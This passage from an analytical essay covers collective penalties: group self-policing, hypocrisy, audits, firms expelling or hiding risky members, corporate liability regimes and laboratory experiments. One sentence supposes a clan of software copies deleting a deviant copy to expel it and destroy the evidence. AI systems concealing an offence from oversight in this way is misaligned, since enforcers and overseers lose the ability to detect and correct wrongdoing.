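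If everyone drinks, each man loses $21 a month in fines but keeps the drinking, which is worth $30 to him, so the squad would do best to drink and pay the fines. But each man can save $2 in fines by spending $1 on pressing the others to stay sober, so all ten do it and all ten stay sober. Each man then loses $30 + $1 + $1 = $32, which is $11 more than if they had left each other alone.

This is hyper-compliance, mutual control within a group that goes beyond what the members' own interests justify. No one in the squad has made a mistake, since each man who presses his comrades benefits from their sobriety while they bear its cost. The men could agree to stop pressing each other, but each would then gain by starting again. If each man's pressure prevents one offence, hyper-compliance occurs when L is greater than k but less than (c + k)/n, where n is the size of the group. This can happen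 only when pressure costs very little compared with obeying. When pressure costs $5 a month, as in the ordinary squad, no fine makes the men over-control each other.

Heckathorn (1996) analyzed a similar trap, the altruist's dilemma, in *The Dynamics and Dilemmas of Collective Action*. When a shared benefit loses enough value relative to the cost of contributing to it, the prisoner's dilemma becomes a situation where everyone is better off if nobody contributes. Selfish people do well because they all refuse, but considerate people contribute because others want them to, and they all end up worse off. His example was gift-giving in his own extended family. The older relatives decided that the adults were spending too much on each other, so each adult drew one name from a hat and bought a present only for that person. The squad's members also end up worse off by contributing, but they do it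 under pressure rather than out of kindness.

Hyper-compliance may suit the enforcer, who gets complete obedience for a fine of $10. Whether it suits society depends on the harm the rule prevents. If the sergeant set the fine so that the squad's total expected payment of $20 per offence matched the harm done, then sobriety costs $30 a man and prevents only $20 of harm, which is also over-deterrence. If each offence does $50 of harm, the squad's zeal makes up for a fine that was too low.

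### Hypocrisy

In the ordinary squad with the $100 fine, pressing the others costs a man $5 (k) and saves him $20 (L), while staying sober himself costs him $30 (c) and saves him $20. He is therefore best off telling the others not to drink and drinking in secret. If the other nine obey, he loses $35 a month, compared with $45 if he stayed sober too. This hypocrisy, urging others to do what he does not do himself, leaves him better off whenever L is greater than k but less than c, which here means any fine between $25 and $150. He has to keep his drinking secret, because his comrades' disapproval would cost him at least the $10 he gained.

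Hypocrisy can help the enforcer, because even a squad of ten hypocrites can be obedient when each member is under pressure from the other nine. In *Collective Action and the Second-Order Free-Rider Problem*, Heckathorn (1989) found that people's willingness to make others cooperate was surprisingly robust compared with their willingness to cooperate themselves. He concluded that hypocrisy may help collective action begin and keep it going in hard times. A group in which most people have stopped keeping a rule, but still complain when others break it, may be easier to bring back to obedience than one where nobody complains.

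The men in the example are identical, but members of real groups differ in how much they comply and enforce. In the experiments in *Norm Enforcement in Heterogeneous Groups* (2008), isolated minorities tended to enforce the majority's norms without following them, whereas majorities tended to follow the norms without enforcing them.

People may also enforce rules to look sincere. Kim and Zuckerman Sivan, in *Faking It Is Hard to Do*, discuss an argument by Willer, Kuwabara and Macy that audiences see enforcers as more sincere than bystanders, even though enforcers are more likely to have broken the norm in private. If this is right, an officer who asks a squad for names should be careful with the first man to speak up, because accusing someone else moves suspicion away from a guilty man and makes him look loyal to the rule.

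### Disciplining those who look away

At the $20 fine, each man leaves enforcing the rule to the others, which social scientists call the second-order free-rider problem. Punishing those who fail to punish raises the same problem again, because someone must then punish those who fail to do that, and so on without end.

Levine and Modica (2016), in *Peer discipline and incentives within groups*, show that a group can solve the problem if nobody knows which round of checking will be the last. In their model the members sit in a circle. After everyone has acted, there may be an audit round, in which each member checks whether his neighbor kept the rule and punishes him if the evidence suggests he didn't. Another round may follow, in which each member checks whether his neighbor carried out the previous audit, and so on. After every round, the game ends with a probability the group agreed on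 at the start. If everyone knew which round was the last, nobody would bother to audit in it, since no one would check up on them. By the same reasoning, nobody would audit in any earlier round either.

Suppose that a punishment costs the person punished $100 and an audit costs the auditor $10. A member who does his duty looks guilty 10% of the time, and one who shirks looks guilty 60% of the time. Shirking an audit saves $10 but raises the chance of a bad report by 50 percentage points. The threat of punishment deters shirking if the chance of a further round of auditing is at least 20%, because 0.2 × 0.5 × $100 = $10. Likewise, deterring an initial offence worth $20 to the offender requires at least a 40% chance that auditing will start.

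With these probabilities the group holds half an audit round per person on average. Each round costs a member $10 in effort and $10 in undeserved punishments, so the scheme costs him $10 on average. A higher chance of further rounds would also deter shirking, but it would waste more effort and punish more innocent members, so the group should choose the lowest chance that works. If an audit cost more than $50, no chance of a further round would be high enough to keep members checking each other.

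*Sustainable institutionalized punishment requires elimination of second-order free-riders* (2012) reached a similar conclusion with an evolutionary model, in which successful strategies spread through a population whose members interact with their neighbors. Members can pay in advance into a fund for punishing cheats. The fund survives only if the group also punishes members who don't contribute, severely enough to stop them from taking over. These members are easy to identify because contributions are due in advance. When members punish each other directly, nobody can tell a reluctant punisher from a willing one until somebody breaks the rule.

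Levine and Modica also disagree with the common view that large groups can't organize themselves. In their model, a group of any size will make everyone contribute if its punishments are strong enough and the benefit per member is large enough. They note that in 2010 farm subsidies were 16% of the value of farm output in Canada and 20% in the European Union, although the EU had more than ten times Canada's population. The comparison fits their model, but two cases can't rule out other explanations. The model also assumes that each auditor stays close to the person he audits, however big the group is. This may hold for farmers who know their neighbors, but probably not for a city district.

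Members also have a reason to forgive, because once an offence has happened, audits can no longer prevent it and everyone would like to cancel them. If members expect this, the threat of audits does not deter them. Levine and Modica conclude that discipline lasts only if it is hard for the group to meet again and call it off, and they imagine members smashing their phones after the first meeting to make this harder. By this argument, men who share a barracks may be bad at keeping up a threat against each other, because they can agree to drop it any evening.

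Groups can also reduce the need for auditing by shaping what members want. *The whip and the Bible* (Dutta, 2021) treats internalization, a willingness to do one's bit without any threat, as something a group can invest in as an alternative to punishment. In the squad, a man who felt ashamed of drinking would need less watching.

### Norms against the common good

So far, members' regulatory interest has supported the rule. Kitts (2006), in *Collective Action, Rival Incentives, and the Emergence of Antisocial Norms*, used computer simulations to find out when it opposes the rule. In his simulations, a central authority offers incentives to work for a collective good, and members can also press each other to work or to slack. He varied the value of the incentive, the strength of peer influence, and rivalness, the degree to which one member's reward comes at another's expense.

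Suppose three salespeople share their firm's profits. When one of them makes her sales target, each of the three gets $4 in extra profit. The manager also gives a bonus to one person, drawn by lot from those who made their targets. If all three succeed, each has a one in three chance of the bonus, but if one slacks, the other two each have a one in two chance. One person's success therefore costs each of the others a sixth of the bonus on average. If the bonus is $12, that is $2, less than the $4 they gain, so they encourage her. If the bonus is $60, they lose $10 and do better to persuade her to slack. A larger bonus for work can therefore give the staff a reason to pressure each other to work less.

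Kitts found that peer pressure supported the collective good over a broad range of conditions, but that antisocial norms appeared under others. A follow-up, *Dynamics and Stability of Collective Action Norms* (2008), used simulation and mathematical analysis and concluded that the familiar effects of incentives, cohesion and second-order free riding may reverse under those other conditions. Larger incentives can reduce effort, close groups can do worse than loose ones, and members who don't help enforce the norm can do some good because the norm is antisocial.

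A collective fine usually avoids this problem, since everyone pays the same amount and everyone gains when an offence doesn't happen. But if the enforcer excuses only the first person to inform, the incentive becomes rival. The first informer escapes the fine and the others no longer can, so they have a reason to punish informers. The enforcer can avoid this by excusing the whole group as soon as anyone names the offender.

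### Cohesion helps obedience and revolt

The close friends who over-controlled each other would also make good rebels, because they can coordinate more easily and trust each other to hold out. Suppose their chance of a successful revolt is 0.6 instead of 0.4. The table compares what each man loses per month in their squad and in the ordinary one.

| Fine per detected offence | Ordinary squad (k = $5, w = 0.4) | Close squad (k = $1, w = 0.6) |
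|---|---|---|
| $10 | Everyone drinks, $21 | Everyone obeys, $32 (hyper-compliance) |
| $20 | Everyone drinks, $42 | Everyone obeys, $33 |
| $100 | Everyone obeys, $45 | Everyone obeys, $41 |
| $300 | Everyone obeys, $65 | Revolt, $54 |
| $500 | Revolt, $81 | Revolt, $62 |

The ordinary squad polices itself at fines between $25 and $400. The close squad starts policing itself at $5 but revolts at $190. Close friends might also be better at preventing accidents, which would make obedience cheaper. If they halved their unavoidable offences, they would revolt at $380, still a little sooner than the ordinary squad. These figures depend on the invented numbers, and a close group with no realistic chance of winning would keep obeying. The general point still holds, because pressure among members works the same way whatever they use it for. Levine and Modica's circle of auditors could enforce a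 drinking ban, a strike or a vow of silence.

Cohesion has one effect that favors only the enforcer. Chapkovski (2021) points out in *Strike one hundred to educate one* that a would-be offender who cares about the others may hold back because they would suffer for what he did. Chapkovski's laboratory test nevertheless found collective sanctions ineffective overall.

In the economic models of Dillbary and Miceli, a heavier expected penalty deters more. In Heckathorn's theory, the group can also resist, so a heavier penalty can reduce obedience, by an amount that depends on a quality of the group that the enforcer usually can't measure. Obedience can also fall without warning. The ordinary squad obeys just as fully under a $390 fine as under a $100 one, so a sergeant who raises the fine a little every month will see no drop in obedience until he passes $400.

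## The incentive to expel, disown or hide a risky member

The sergeant's squad always has the same ten men, and they cannot lower his one-in-five chance of noticing an offence. Many groups can change both their membership and the chance that an offence is detected. A firm can dismiss a clerk it distrusts, or keep quiet about what he did. Either choice may save the firm money without preventing any harm.

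### Four responses

A group can monitor or expel a risky member before he commits an offence, and it can report him or conceal the offence afterwards.

Suppose that he brings the group b a year. Monitoring him costs m a year and cuts the yearly chance of an offence from p₀ to p₁, and each offence costs the group S. After an offence the group pays R if it reports him. If it hides the offence, the enforcer discovers it with probability g, and the group then pays C. A group that looks only at its own costs will

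- monitor him if (p₀ − p₁) × S > m and he is still worth keeping
- expel him if p₁ × S > b − m and p₀ × S > b, so that he costs more than he brings in whether or not anyone watches him
- report him if g × C > R
- conceal the offence if g × C < R.

If S is small enough, the group does none of these things before an offence and simply puts up with the risk.

### When expulsion pays

Suppose a member is worth 10 a year to his group. Monitoring him costs 4 a year and cuts the chance of an offence from 5% to 1%. Each offence does 400 of harm to outsiders, and we assume for now that the enforcer detects every one. The table shows the group's yearly gain from him under three sanctions.

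| Sanction per offence | Keep him unwatched | Keep and monitor him | Expel him |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 7.5 | 5.5 | 0 |
| 400 | −10 | 2 | 0 |
| 800 | −30 | −2 | 0 |

Monitoring becomes worthwhile for the group once the sanction exceeds 100. At 400, which equals the harm, the group gains 2 a year by keeping and monitoring the risky member. Above 600, the group loses by keeping him even with monitoring, so at 800 it expels him.

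If he then offends outside at his old rate of 5%, the expected harm rises from 4 a year to 20, so the group saves 2 a year while everyone else bears 16 a year more harm. Another group might take him in and watch him, but if every group faces the same sanction of 800, each will make the same calculation, and he is likely to end up somewhere nobody monitors him.

Expulsion sometimes prevents harm instead of moving it elsewhere. A pharmacist who loses his job can't steal from the pharmacy's shelves, and a dismissed broker has no clients to defraud. *Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (Arlen and Kraakman, 1997), a study of how the law should hold firms liable for their employees, cites a test from the legal scholar Alan Sykes. An enterprise fully causes a harm if dissolving the enterprise would eliminate the chance of that harm, and partly causes it if dissolution would only make the harm less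 likely. By this test, a chemical plant fully causes its own waste. The group in the example causes none of the member's offences, because he would commit more without it.

Economists usually recommend a sanction equal to the harm. Arlen and Kraakman want a firm to pay the full cost of its employees' wrongs so that its prices reflect that cost and it produces less if its products are not worth the damage. This argument works for the chemical plant, where less production means less waste, but it can fail for a risky person. Suppose that each offence does 700 of harm and the sanction is also 700. A monitored member now costs the group 4 + 7 = 11 a year and brings in 10, so the group expels him. Keeping him would have cost society a net 1 a year, but his offences outside the group cost it 35 a year. The sanction equals the harm and still causes over-exclusion, because the group pays for his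 offences only while he is a member.

In principle the enforcer could pay the group for the offences it prevents, which in this case would be worth 28 a year. Arlen and Kraakman reject such rewards for firms because the government would have to pay every firm, including those where nothing happened, and a firm that earned money by reporting misconduct might encourage it.

Over-exclusion also affects people who pose no risk. Suppose that one in five applicants with an old conviction has a 5% yearly chance of offending, that the others have none, and that the group can neither tell them apart nor watch them. The average risk is 1%. If a member brings the group a benefit of 10 a year, then at a sanction of 800 each applicant is worth 10 − 8 = 2 to the group, and it admits them all. At a sanction of 1,200 each is worth 10 − 12 = −2, so the group rejects them all, including the four in five who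 pose no risk.

### Disowning after the fact

A group that waits until something goes wrong may still be able to limit its losses by disowning the offender, declaring that he is no longer a member so that the enforcer does not hold the group responsible for his acts. Roman law allowed something similar. The head of a household was liable for the wrongs of his sons and slaves, but as Miceli explains, he could hand over the offender instead of paying the damages. He usually lost this right if he had taken part in the wrong himself.

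The right of surrender capped the master's loss at whatever the dependent was worth to him, which weakened his reason to monitor. Suppose the member in the example is worth 80 to his group over his remaining years in it. If the group must pay 400 for an offence, monitoring saves it 0.04 × 400 = 16 a year and costs 4. If it can surrender him instead, monitoring saves only 0.04 × 80 = 3.2, less than the 4 it costs, so the group stops watching him. Roman surrender at least put the offender under somebody who had reason to control him. When a group merely announces that a member has left, nobody takes over that control, and he may go on working with his old friends.

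An enforcer can prevent this by holding the group liable for anyone who was a member at the time of the offence. The group then has to choose, before any offence takes place, between monitoring a risky member and expelling him.

### When hiding pays

A group deciding whether to hide an offence compares a certain loss with the risk of a larger one. Suppose it loses 100 if it reports the offence and 400 if it hides the offence and the enforcer discovers it. With a 10% chance of discovery, hiding loses the group 40 on average, so it stays silent. At 50%, the average loss from hiding is 200, so it reports. The two losses are equal at 25%, because 0.25 × 400 = 100.

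An enforcer might respond to cover-ups by doubling both penalties, to 200 for reporting and 800 for discovered concealment. The group would still break even at a 25% chance of discovery, because the threshold is R/C and scaling both penalties equally doesn't change it. Starting from the original penalties of 100 and 400, the enforcer could lower the threshold to 10% by either raising the penalty for concealment to 1,000 or cutting the penalty for reporting to 40.

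A group that expects to hide offences also has less reason to prevent them. If the chance of discovery is 10%, the group loses only 40 on average per offence. Monitoring is not worthwhile until that loss reaches 100, so the group keeps the member and does not watch him. He offends at the old rate of 5% and outsiders suffer 20 a year, the same harm as if the group had expelled him. If an enforcer sees no expulsions and no reports, the group may be well run or may be good at hiding offences. Garlington had the same problem when he could not tell whether the battalion was hiding culprits or innocent.

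By deleting a deviant copy, a clan of software copies might both expel the offender and destroy the evidence, whereas a person who is dismissed or evicted can still tell others what happened.

### A firm that would rather not look

The exclusion example leaves out the evidence that monitoring produces. Arlen (1994) argued in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* that a firm liable for every offence the government can prove may decide not to monitor its employees, to avoid creating such evidence.

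She and Kraakman later illustrated the argument with numbers. If a firm doesn't monitor, five of its employees commit an offence and the government catches one in five. If it does monitor, only three offend, but the government catches half of them because it can subpoena what the firm has found. With a fine of 400, the firm expects to pay 5 × 0.2 × 400 = 400 if it doesn't monitor and 3 × 0.5 × 400 = 600 if it does, plus the cost of monitoring. Doubling the fine to 800 raises these expected fines to 800 and 1,200, which widens the gap, so no fine of any size would lead this firm to monitor.

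Arlen and Kraakman distinguish two effects of monitoring. It reduces the number of offences, which they call the deterrent effect, and it raises the chance of a fine for each remaining offence, which they call the liability enhancement effect. Their main example is a brokerage that tapes its brokers' telephone calls. The tapes discourage fraud and also record it. The government found signs of illegal trading in the records of the trading firm Princeton Newport, and later used the firm's documents and taped calls as evidence against it.

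If the deterrent effect is the larger one, a big enough fine will make the firm monitor, but it has to be very big. In a second version of their example, monitoring cuts the number of offenders from five to two and raises the chance of detection from one in five to one in three. If each offence does 400 of harm, monitoring prevents 1,200 of harm. The standard fine is the harm divided by the chance of detection, which is 1,200 when that chance is one in three. At that level, monitoring cuts the firm's expected fines from 1,200 to 800, so the firm saves only a third of the harm prevented. The government would have to raise the fine to 3,600 for the firm to save the full 1,200. The firm would then expect to pay 1,200 for each offence that still happened, three times the harm.

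In the exclusion example, a group that expects to pay more than 600 for an offence expels the member. A fine heavy enough to make a firm watch its employees can therefore also make it dismiss people it ought to keep and watch. Arlen and Kraakman similarly find, in general terms, that such a fine makes firms produce too little and spend too much on prevention, which in their terminology includes screening and firing.

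The firm can also bluff. If employees believe its announcement that it will monitor them, only three offend, and a firm that secretly doesn't monitor expects to pay 3 × 0.2 × 400 = 240 instead of 600. Employees can work this out, so they may ignore the announcement. A threat to report has the same weakness, because after an offence a report only brings the firm a fine. The threat of audits in Levine and Modica's model had this weakness too.

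### Credit for monitoring and reporting

Arlen and Kraakman considered several ways to avoid punishing firms for looking for misconduct. One is to forbid the government from using a firm's own findings against it. By the end of 1996, at least eighteen U.S. states had created such a privilege for environmental audits. Arlen and Kraakman doubted that a firm would hand over its employees and trust prosecutors not to use that disclosure against the firm. The audit privilege avoids this problem by keeping the findings out of every case, but that includes cases against the guilty employees, so much of the deterrence is lost.

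Another method is to cut the fine as detection improves, so that the firm always expects to pay 400 for an offence that does 400 of harm. In the first example, the fine is 2,000 if the firm doesn't monitor and 800 if it does. The firm expects to pay 5 × 400 = 2,000 without monitoring and 3 × 400 = 1,200 with it, so it monitors if that costs less than 800 and its employees can see it monitoring. This does not solve the problem of reporting, because a firm that has already found an offence still faces a certain fine if it reports it and only a chance of one if it doesn't.

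They prefer what they call a composite regime, which has two fines. A firm that monitored, investigated and reported pays the lower fine, and any other firm pays the higher, default fine. Suppose monitoring costs 200. The lower fine is the harm divided by the chance of detection, or 400/0.5 = 800. The default fine, D, has to meet two conditions.

1. Before any offence, monitoring must be the cheaper plan. A firm that monitors expects to pay 200 + 3 × 0.5 × 800 = 1,400, and one that doesn't expects to pay 5 × 0.2 × D = D. So D has to be at least 1,400.
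2. After the firm finds an offence, reporting must be cheaper than silence. If the government would discover four in five of the offences that the firm knows about, 0.8 × D has to be at least 800, which makes D at least 1,000.

A default fine of 1,400 meets both. If the government would discover only two offences in five, the second condition requires 2,000.

The firm now gains by carrying out its promises, so its employees have reason to believe them. The drawback is that a court has to judge whether the monitoring was good enough. Arlen and Kraakman think this is easier than it sounds, because the court need only ask whether one more precaution would have been worth its cost. They also favor, in many cases, separate credits for monitoring and for reporting. If a firm must do everything right to earn any reduction, it may give up on monitoring when it expects to fail on reporting.

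In Corporate Crime Reporter's 2013 interview *NYU Law Professor Jennifer Arlen on Corporate Crime and Prosecutorial Discretion*, Arlen opposed fully excusing firms that report their own crimes, because a firm could design its pay to encourage crime, report the crime and keep the profits. She also opposed excusing firms merely for having a compliance program, which she considered too easy to fake. Using a formal model of employers and employees, Angelucci and Han likewise found that the best policy is a partial amnesty for employers whose employees report misconduct.

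Even the lower fine can lead a group to expel a risky member. In the exclusion example, it comes to an expected 400 per offence, and the group keeps him. If an offence does 700 of harm, the expected fine rises to 700 and the group expels him, however well it would have watched him. To prevent that, the enforcer has to set the expected fine below the harm, and the group may then profit from some offences. Arlen's worry about profit is strongest where an offence earns the group money, as price fixing does. It is much weaker where the member offends for his own benefit and the group gains nothing, so the enforcer can lower the fine further in those cases.

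### Whether firms actually report

U.S. law already has such a system. Since 1991 the federal Sentencing Guidelines have reduced fines for firms that met certain duties. Arlen and Kahan report in *Corporate Governance Regulation Through Non-Prosecution* that firms that run an effective compliance program, report themselves and cooperate generally avoid a formal conviction and pay less.

Coffee (2022) thinks the system largely fails to deter. He writes that companies rarely report their own misconduct despite the legal incentives, that even record fines seldom move a company's share price, and that courts give extraordinarily generous credit for compliance plans that have failed. In the concealment example, this corresponds to a C that is too small. When a firm can easily absorb the penalty for a discovered cover-up, a discount for confessing is not worth much.

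Arlen had said in the 2013 interview that firms often reported themselves, particularly for foreign bribery, but she had also noticed that lawyers often advise firms to stay silent when the government is unlikely to find out. The two accounts are compatible, since a firm may report a bribe that a foreign prosecutor has already noticed and hide one that nobody else knows about. Neither observer can say what share of offences firms report, because nobody can count the offences that stay hidden.

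Arlen also warned that prosecutors who come to rely on investigations that firms pay for may spend less on their own. With the penalties of 100 and 400, groups report if the government discovers half of all hidden offences. If prosecutors cut their detective work in response and discover only one in five, the chance of discovery falls below the 25% threshold for every group, and the groups stop reporting.

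A group that gets credit for handing over an offender can partly choose whom to hand over. *Corporate Liability, Risk Shifting, and the Paradox of Compliance* (1999) describes how the trend of rewarding good corporate citizens encouraged prosecutors to build cases on the conviction of subordinates. Arlen argues that the people responsible are usually higher up in management, and Arlen (2022) wants firms to supply evidence on the full scope of the misconduct and everyone who took part. A firm that gives up a junior employee but keeps a manager who was also responsible disowns one member and hides another's offence.

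### Which remedy fits which problem

The enforcer can also discourage expulsion by charging the group for a former member's offences for a time. If the group in the first example pays 800 for any offence he commits in the year after it expels him, expulsion costs it 0.05 × 800 = 40 and keeping him costs it 2, so it keeps him. But refusing a newcomer still costs nothing, so the group will be more careful about admitting anyone like him. It might also hold on to a member who wants to leave, which could be worse for him than expulsion.

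| Remedy | Effect on exclusion | Effect on concealment |
|---|---|---|
| Cut all penalties in the same proportion | Reduces it | None |
| Cut the penalty only for offences the group reports | Reduces it | Reduces it |
| Cut the penalty for groups that monitor, whether or not they report | Reduces it | None |
| Charge the group for former members | Reduces expulsions, increases refusals | None |
| Raise the penalty only for hidden offences | None, or increases it | Reduces it |
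| Discover more offences from outside | None, or increases it | Reduces it |

The last two remedies can increase exclusion because hiding an offence protects the group from the penalty. Suppose that a reported offence costs the group 800, a discovered cover-up costs 3,200, and the enforcer discovers one hidden offence in twenty. Hiding an offence then costs the group 160 on average, so it keeps the member, monitors him and hides any offence he commits. If the enforcer starts to discover half of hidden offences, hiding one costs 1,600 on average. The group would then have to report his offences and pay 800 for each, so it expels him instead. This ends the cover-ups, but expected harm rises from 4 a year to 20. The enforcer could have avoided this by also cutting the penalty for a reported offence to 400.

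Discounts and threats cannot replace the enforcer's detective work, because a group, like a single offender, can pay only so much. Arlen and Kraakman cite a finding that 35.7% of the organizations convicted of federal crimes between 1984 and 1990 could not afford to compensate for the harm they had done. Suppose that the group in the example can pay at most 2,000, and that the enforcer waives the whole penalty if it monitors and reports. Monitoring then leaves it with 6 a year. If it doesn't monitor and hides every offence, it has 10 − 0.05 × g × 2,000, or 10 − 100g, where g is the chance that the enforcer discovers a hidden offence. Hiding is the better choice whenever g is below one in twenty-five.

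## Laboratory experiments with collective penalties

Researchers cannot count the offences that firms hide, but in a laboratory they can set the fine and the chance of detection and record every move. Many experiments on collective sanctions use the public goods game. Each player in a small group receives some tokens and decides how many to put into a common project. The project pays out more than the players put in, and everyone gets an equal share, including those who contributed nothing. The group earns most if everyone contributes, but each player earns most by keeping his own tokens. The offence in these games is contributing too little.

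### When members can punish each other

Members can control each other only if they have some way to punish misconduct. Chapkovski gave some players this ability in an experiment with 108 students at Columbia University, who played in groups of three that stayed together for 15 rounds. In each round a player had 20 tokens to keep or contribute to a shared project, and every token contributed paid half a token to each of the three. In about one round in three, a computer checked the contributions against a minimum of 11. In some groups, any player below the minimum lost 7 tokens, while in the others all three players lost 7 tokens if even one of them was below it. Some groups of each kind also had a stage in which a player could give up tokens to take twice as many from another member. The table shows the average contribution out of 20.

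| | Players cannot punish each other | Players can punish each other |
|---|---|---|
| Individual fine | 8.20 (24 players) | 11.35 (30 players) |
| Collective fine | 8.06 (27 players) | 10.03 (27 players) |

Without peer punishment, the two fines did equally badly, and by the last round players were contributing only 5 or 6 tokens. Peer punishment raised contributions under both fines, but less under the collective fine, the opposite of what Chapkovski predicted. Contributions fell below the minimum 36% of the time under the collective fine and 31% of the time under the individual one.

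The size of the payoffs may explain why the collective fine did not make players police each other more. A player who gets a free rider to raise his contribution from 0 to 11 tokens gains 5.5 tokens from the project, whichever fine applies. The collective fine adds a third of 7, or about 2.3 tokens, to that gain, and only if nobody else is below the minimum. Players therefore already had a good reason to control each other, and the collective fine increased that incentive by less than half. It was also too small to make contributing the minimum profitable, since contributing 11 tokens costs a player a net 5.5 and saves him at most about 2.3.

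Another limit, Chapkovski points out, is that the computer identified exactly who had broken the rule, at no cost, so the players knew nothing that the enforcer didn't. He therefore tested collective sanctions without the advantage of insider knowledge, a case in which the economic models also favor individual liability.

The evidence that the collective fine did no good is stronger than the evidence that it did harm. The difference between 11.35 and 10.03 is statistically significant, but the test appears to treat every decision as independent, even though the decisions come from only 19 groups whose members influenced each other for 15 rounds. In Chapkovski's simplest regressions, which account for repeated decisions by the same person, the overall effect of the collective fine is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

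He also found a large difference between men and women when players could punish each other. Women contributed 12.0 tokens under the individual fine and 8.1 under the collective one, while men contributed 10.0 and 14.7. The averages imply that only eight men played under the collective fine with peer punishment. Chapkovski, who had not set out to study gender, says the finding needs more work.

### When the group agrees to the fine beforehand

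Collective sanctions are most tempting when nobody is sure who is at fault. Duell, Mengel and colleagues (2023), in *Cooperation through collective punishment and participation*, recreated that uncertainty with 316 players, who played 50 rounds in groups of four. In each round, a player contributed either all 20 of their tokens or none, and each contribution gave all four members 10 tokens each. After each round, the players learned the exact total contributed, but the report each received about any other member was right only 60% of the time.

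Some groups had no punishment. In others, a player could pay 5 tokens to take 15 from another member. In the rest, one player drawn at random decided whether all four, himself included, would lose 20. For each kind of punishment, some groups decided after seeing the results and others had to commit before anyone contributed. When the collective fine was committed to in advance, everyone automatically lost 20 tokens if even one member held back.

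| Punishment | Contributed in the last ten rounds |
|---|---|
| None | 34% |
| Of individuals, decided afterwards | 29% |
| Of the whole group, decided afterwards | 30% |
| Of individuals, committed beforehand | 50% |
| Of the whole group, committed beforehand | 66% |

(The last figure comes from one of their regressions. Another implies 62%.)

A collective fine that players could impose afterwards did not work, probably because whoever imposed it lost 20 tokens himself. Committing to the fine beforehand solved that problem. A player who holds back keeps 20 tokens but loses 10 from the project and 20 to the fine, so he should contribute if he expects everyone else to. If he expects somebody else to hold back, he should hold back too, because he will be fined whatever he does. Everyone contributing and everyone holding back are therefore both stable outcomes. Most groups that had adopted the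 fine reached the better one, and 94% of their members contributed in the last round.

Groups that adopt a fine may already be more cooperative. Duell and colleagues could check this because they asked every member whether he wanted the fine but counted only one randomly drawn answer. Among groups with the same number of supporters, chance therefore decided which ones got the fine. When two of the four members wanted it, 76% contributed with the fine and 43% without. When three did, the figures were 92% and 56%. When only one did, they were 55% and 44%, a difference that could be chance, and members earned slightly less with the fine because they were fined so often.

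The fine also took time to raise earnings. Over the first 25 rounds, groups that could commit to it earned about 38 tokens a round per player, compared with 43 in groups without any punishment. In the last ten rounds, groups that could commit to the fine earned about 40, and groups without punishment earned 37. A group that lasted only a few rounds would have earned more without the fine.

These players are more like the Grameen borrowers, who accepted joint liability in advance, than the soldiers at Fort Brown. They didn't control each other, since under the collective fine a player couldn't single anyone out. Contributions rose because the fine changed what each player stood to gain by holding back. Duell and colleagues call the advantage of the committed collective fine over committed punishment of individuals weak.

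An earlier experiment by Fatas, Morales and Ubeda replaced the group fine with a lottery. If a group's average contribution fell below a threshold, one randomly chosen member was excluded from the group and lost his share of the project. According to Chapkovski, players thought this unfair but cooperated significantly more. He adds that the chance of exclusion rose with the number of people who broke the rule, so cooperating became the profitable choice for a player who expected more rule-breaking. In his view, the design guaranteed the success that the experiment was supposed to test.

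### Lying that nobody can see

In several recent experiments the players can't observe each other at all, so a collective penalty can deter a tempted player only through her own conscience or calculations. Many of these experiments use a task called the Mind Game. A player privately writes down a number, a number then appears on the screen, and she gets a prize if she says that the two match. If a match happens one time in ten, about 10 of 100 honest players would claim the prize. If 40 claim it, roughly 30 of the 90 players without a match must have lied, but nobody can tell which ones.

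Schild reports in *When everyone pays for the wrongdoings of a few* that the threat of a collective penalty cut dishonesty by roughly 40% compared with control conditions in four experiments of this kind. In the example, the number of liars would fall from 30 to 18. He considers this similar to the effect of individual punishment in other studies. The full paper, *Testing the Effectiveness and Endorsement of Collective Punishment*, also covers two surveys. Its 11,020 participants, from Denmark, the UK and the US, far outnumber those in the public goods experiments. People who scored high on emotionality, a personality trait, reacted more strongly to the collective threat. Schild thinks this may reflect concern for the others who would suffer, or fear of a bad outcome.

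Another team compared individual and group penalties in a game where people could earn more by misreporting their taxes. According to Aarhus University's *Punishing the whole group—not just the individual*, more than 700 people in the UK took part, and the risk of punishment reduced cheating. Penalties on the whole group reduced it more than penalties on the cheat alone. The plan for the study, *The Effect of Individual and Group Punishment on Individual and Group-Based Dishonesty*, set the chance of an audit at 30%. The players could not communicate, so they could not restrain or warn each other. More likely, group penalties worked better because some people who would risk a fine themselves would not risk getting strangers fined.

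A penalty also tells people what the authority disapproves of, which may account for part of its effect. Xiao, Lilleholt and colleagues tested this in *The Promises and Perils of Collective Punishment* with 1,556 online players of the Mind Game. One group faced no punishment. Another faced a collective penalty if the group's dishonesty passed a threshold, but the penalty was smaller than what a liar could gain. A third group only read a statement that dishonesty should not pass the same threshold. The penalty reduced lying, but the statement alone reduced it more. Xiao and colleagues suggest that the penalty led some players to calculate whether lying paid, which weakened the message. If so, an enforcer should try announcing the rule clearly before fining anyone. A penalty large enough to deter a selfish person might change the result.

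Collective penalties backfired in two other experiments. In *Collective Punishment and Cheating in the Die-Under-the-Cup Task*, people rolled a die in private and reported the result. Honest reports should average 3.5. The reported average was higher, so the experimenters announced that if it was too high again, they would fine everyone the difference. The average then rose significantly. It did not rise significantly in a second experiment without the threat, so the experimenters concluded that the threat had encouraged cheating.

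The fine in that experiment was a poor deterrent. If each reported point is worth one dollar and twenty people take part, a person who adds one point to his report gains a dollar and raises everyone's fine, including his own, by five cents. He has also just learned that the others are cheating and that he will pay for it, so he may lie more to make up for the fine.

Jiang and Villeval (2022), in *Dishonesty as a Collective-Risk Social Dilemma*, used a harsher penalty. Players in fixed groups of three or six rolled a die three times in each of 20 rounds and earned five tokens for every point they reported. If a group's reports averaged more than 4, there was a 60% chance that all its members would lose their earnings for that round. More than 80% of the players ended up with less than they would have earned if everyone had been honest. Groups did not lie less after losing a round, and some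 players seem to have lied more to make up the loss.

The penalty did not grow once a group had passed the threshold, which gave players a reason to go on lying. In a group that will pass it anyway, a player expects to earn 0.4 × 52.5 = 21 tokens in a round if he is honest and 0.4 × 90 = 36 if he reports three sixes. So a player has a reason to be honest only while his own report might decide whether the group passes, which happens more often in small groups. Groups of three triggered the penalty less often than groups of six. Between 29% and 42% of players in the small groups were clearly dishonest over the whole game, compared with about half in the large ones.

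The threshold also punished innocent players, a problem Garlington would have recognized. Three honest players would average more than 4 by luck in about one round in six, and they had no way to prove their honesty.

### How people react to being punished

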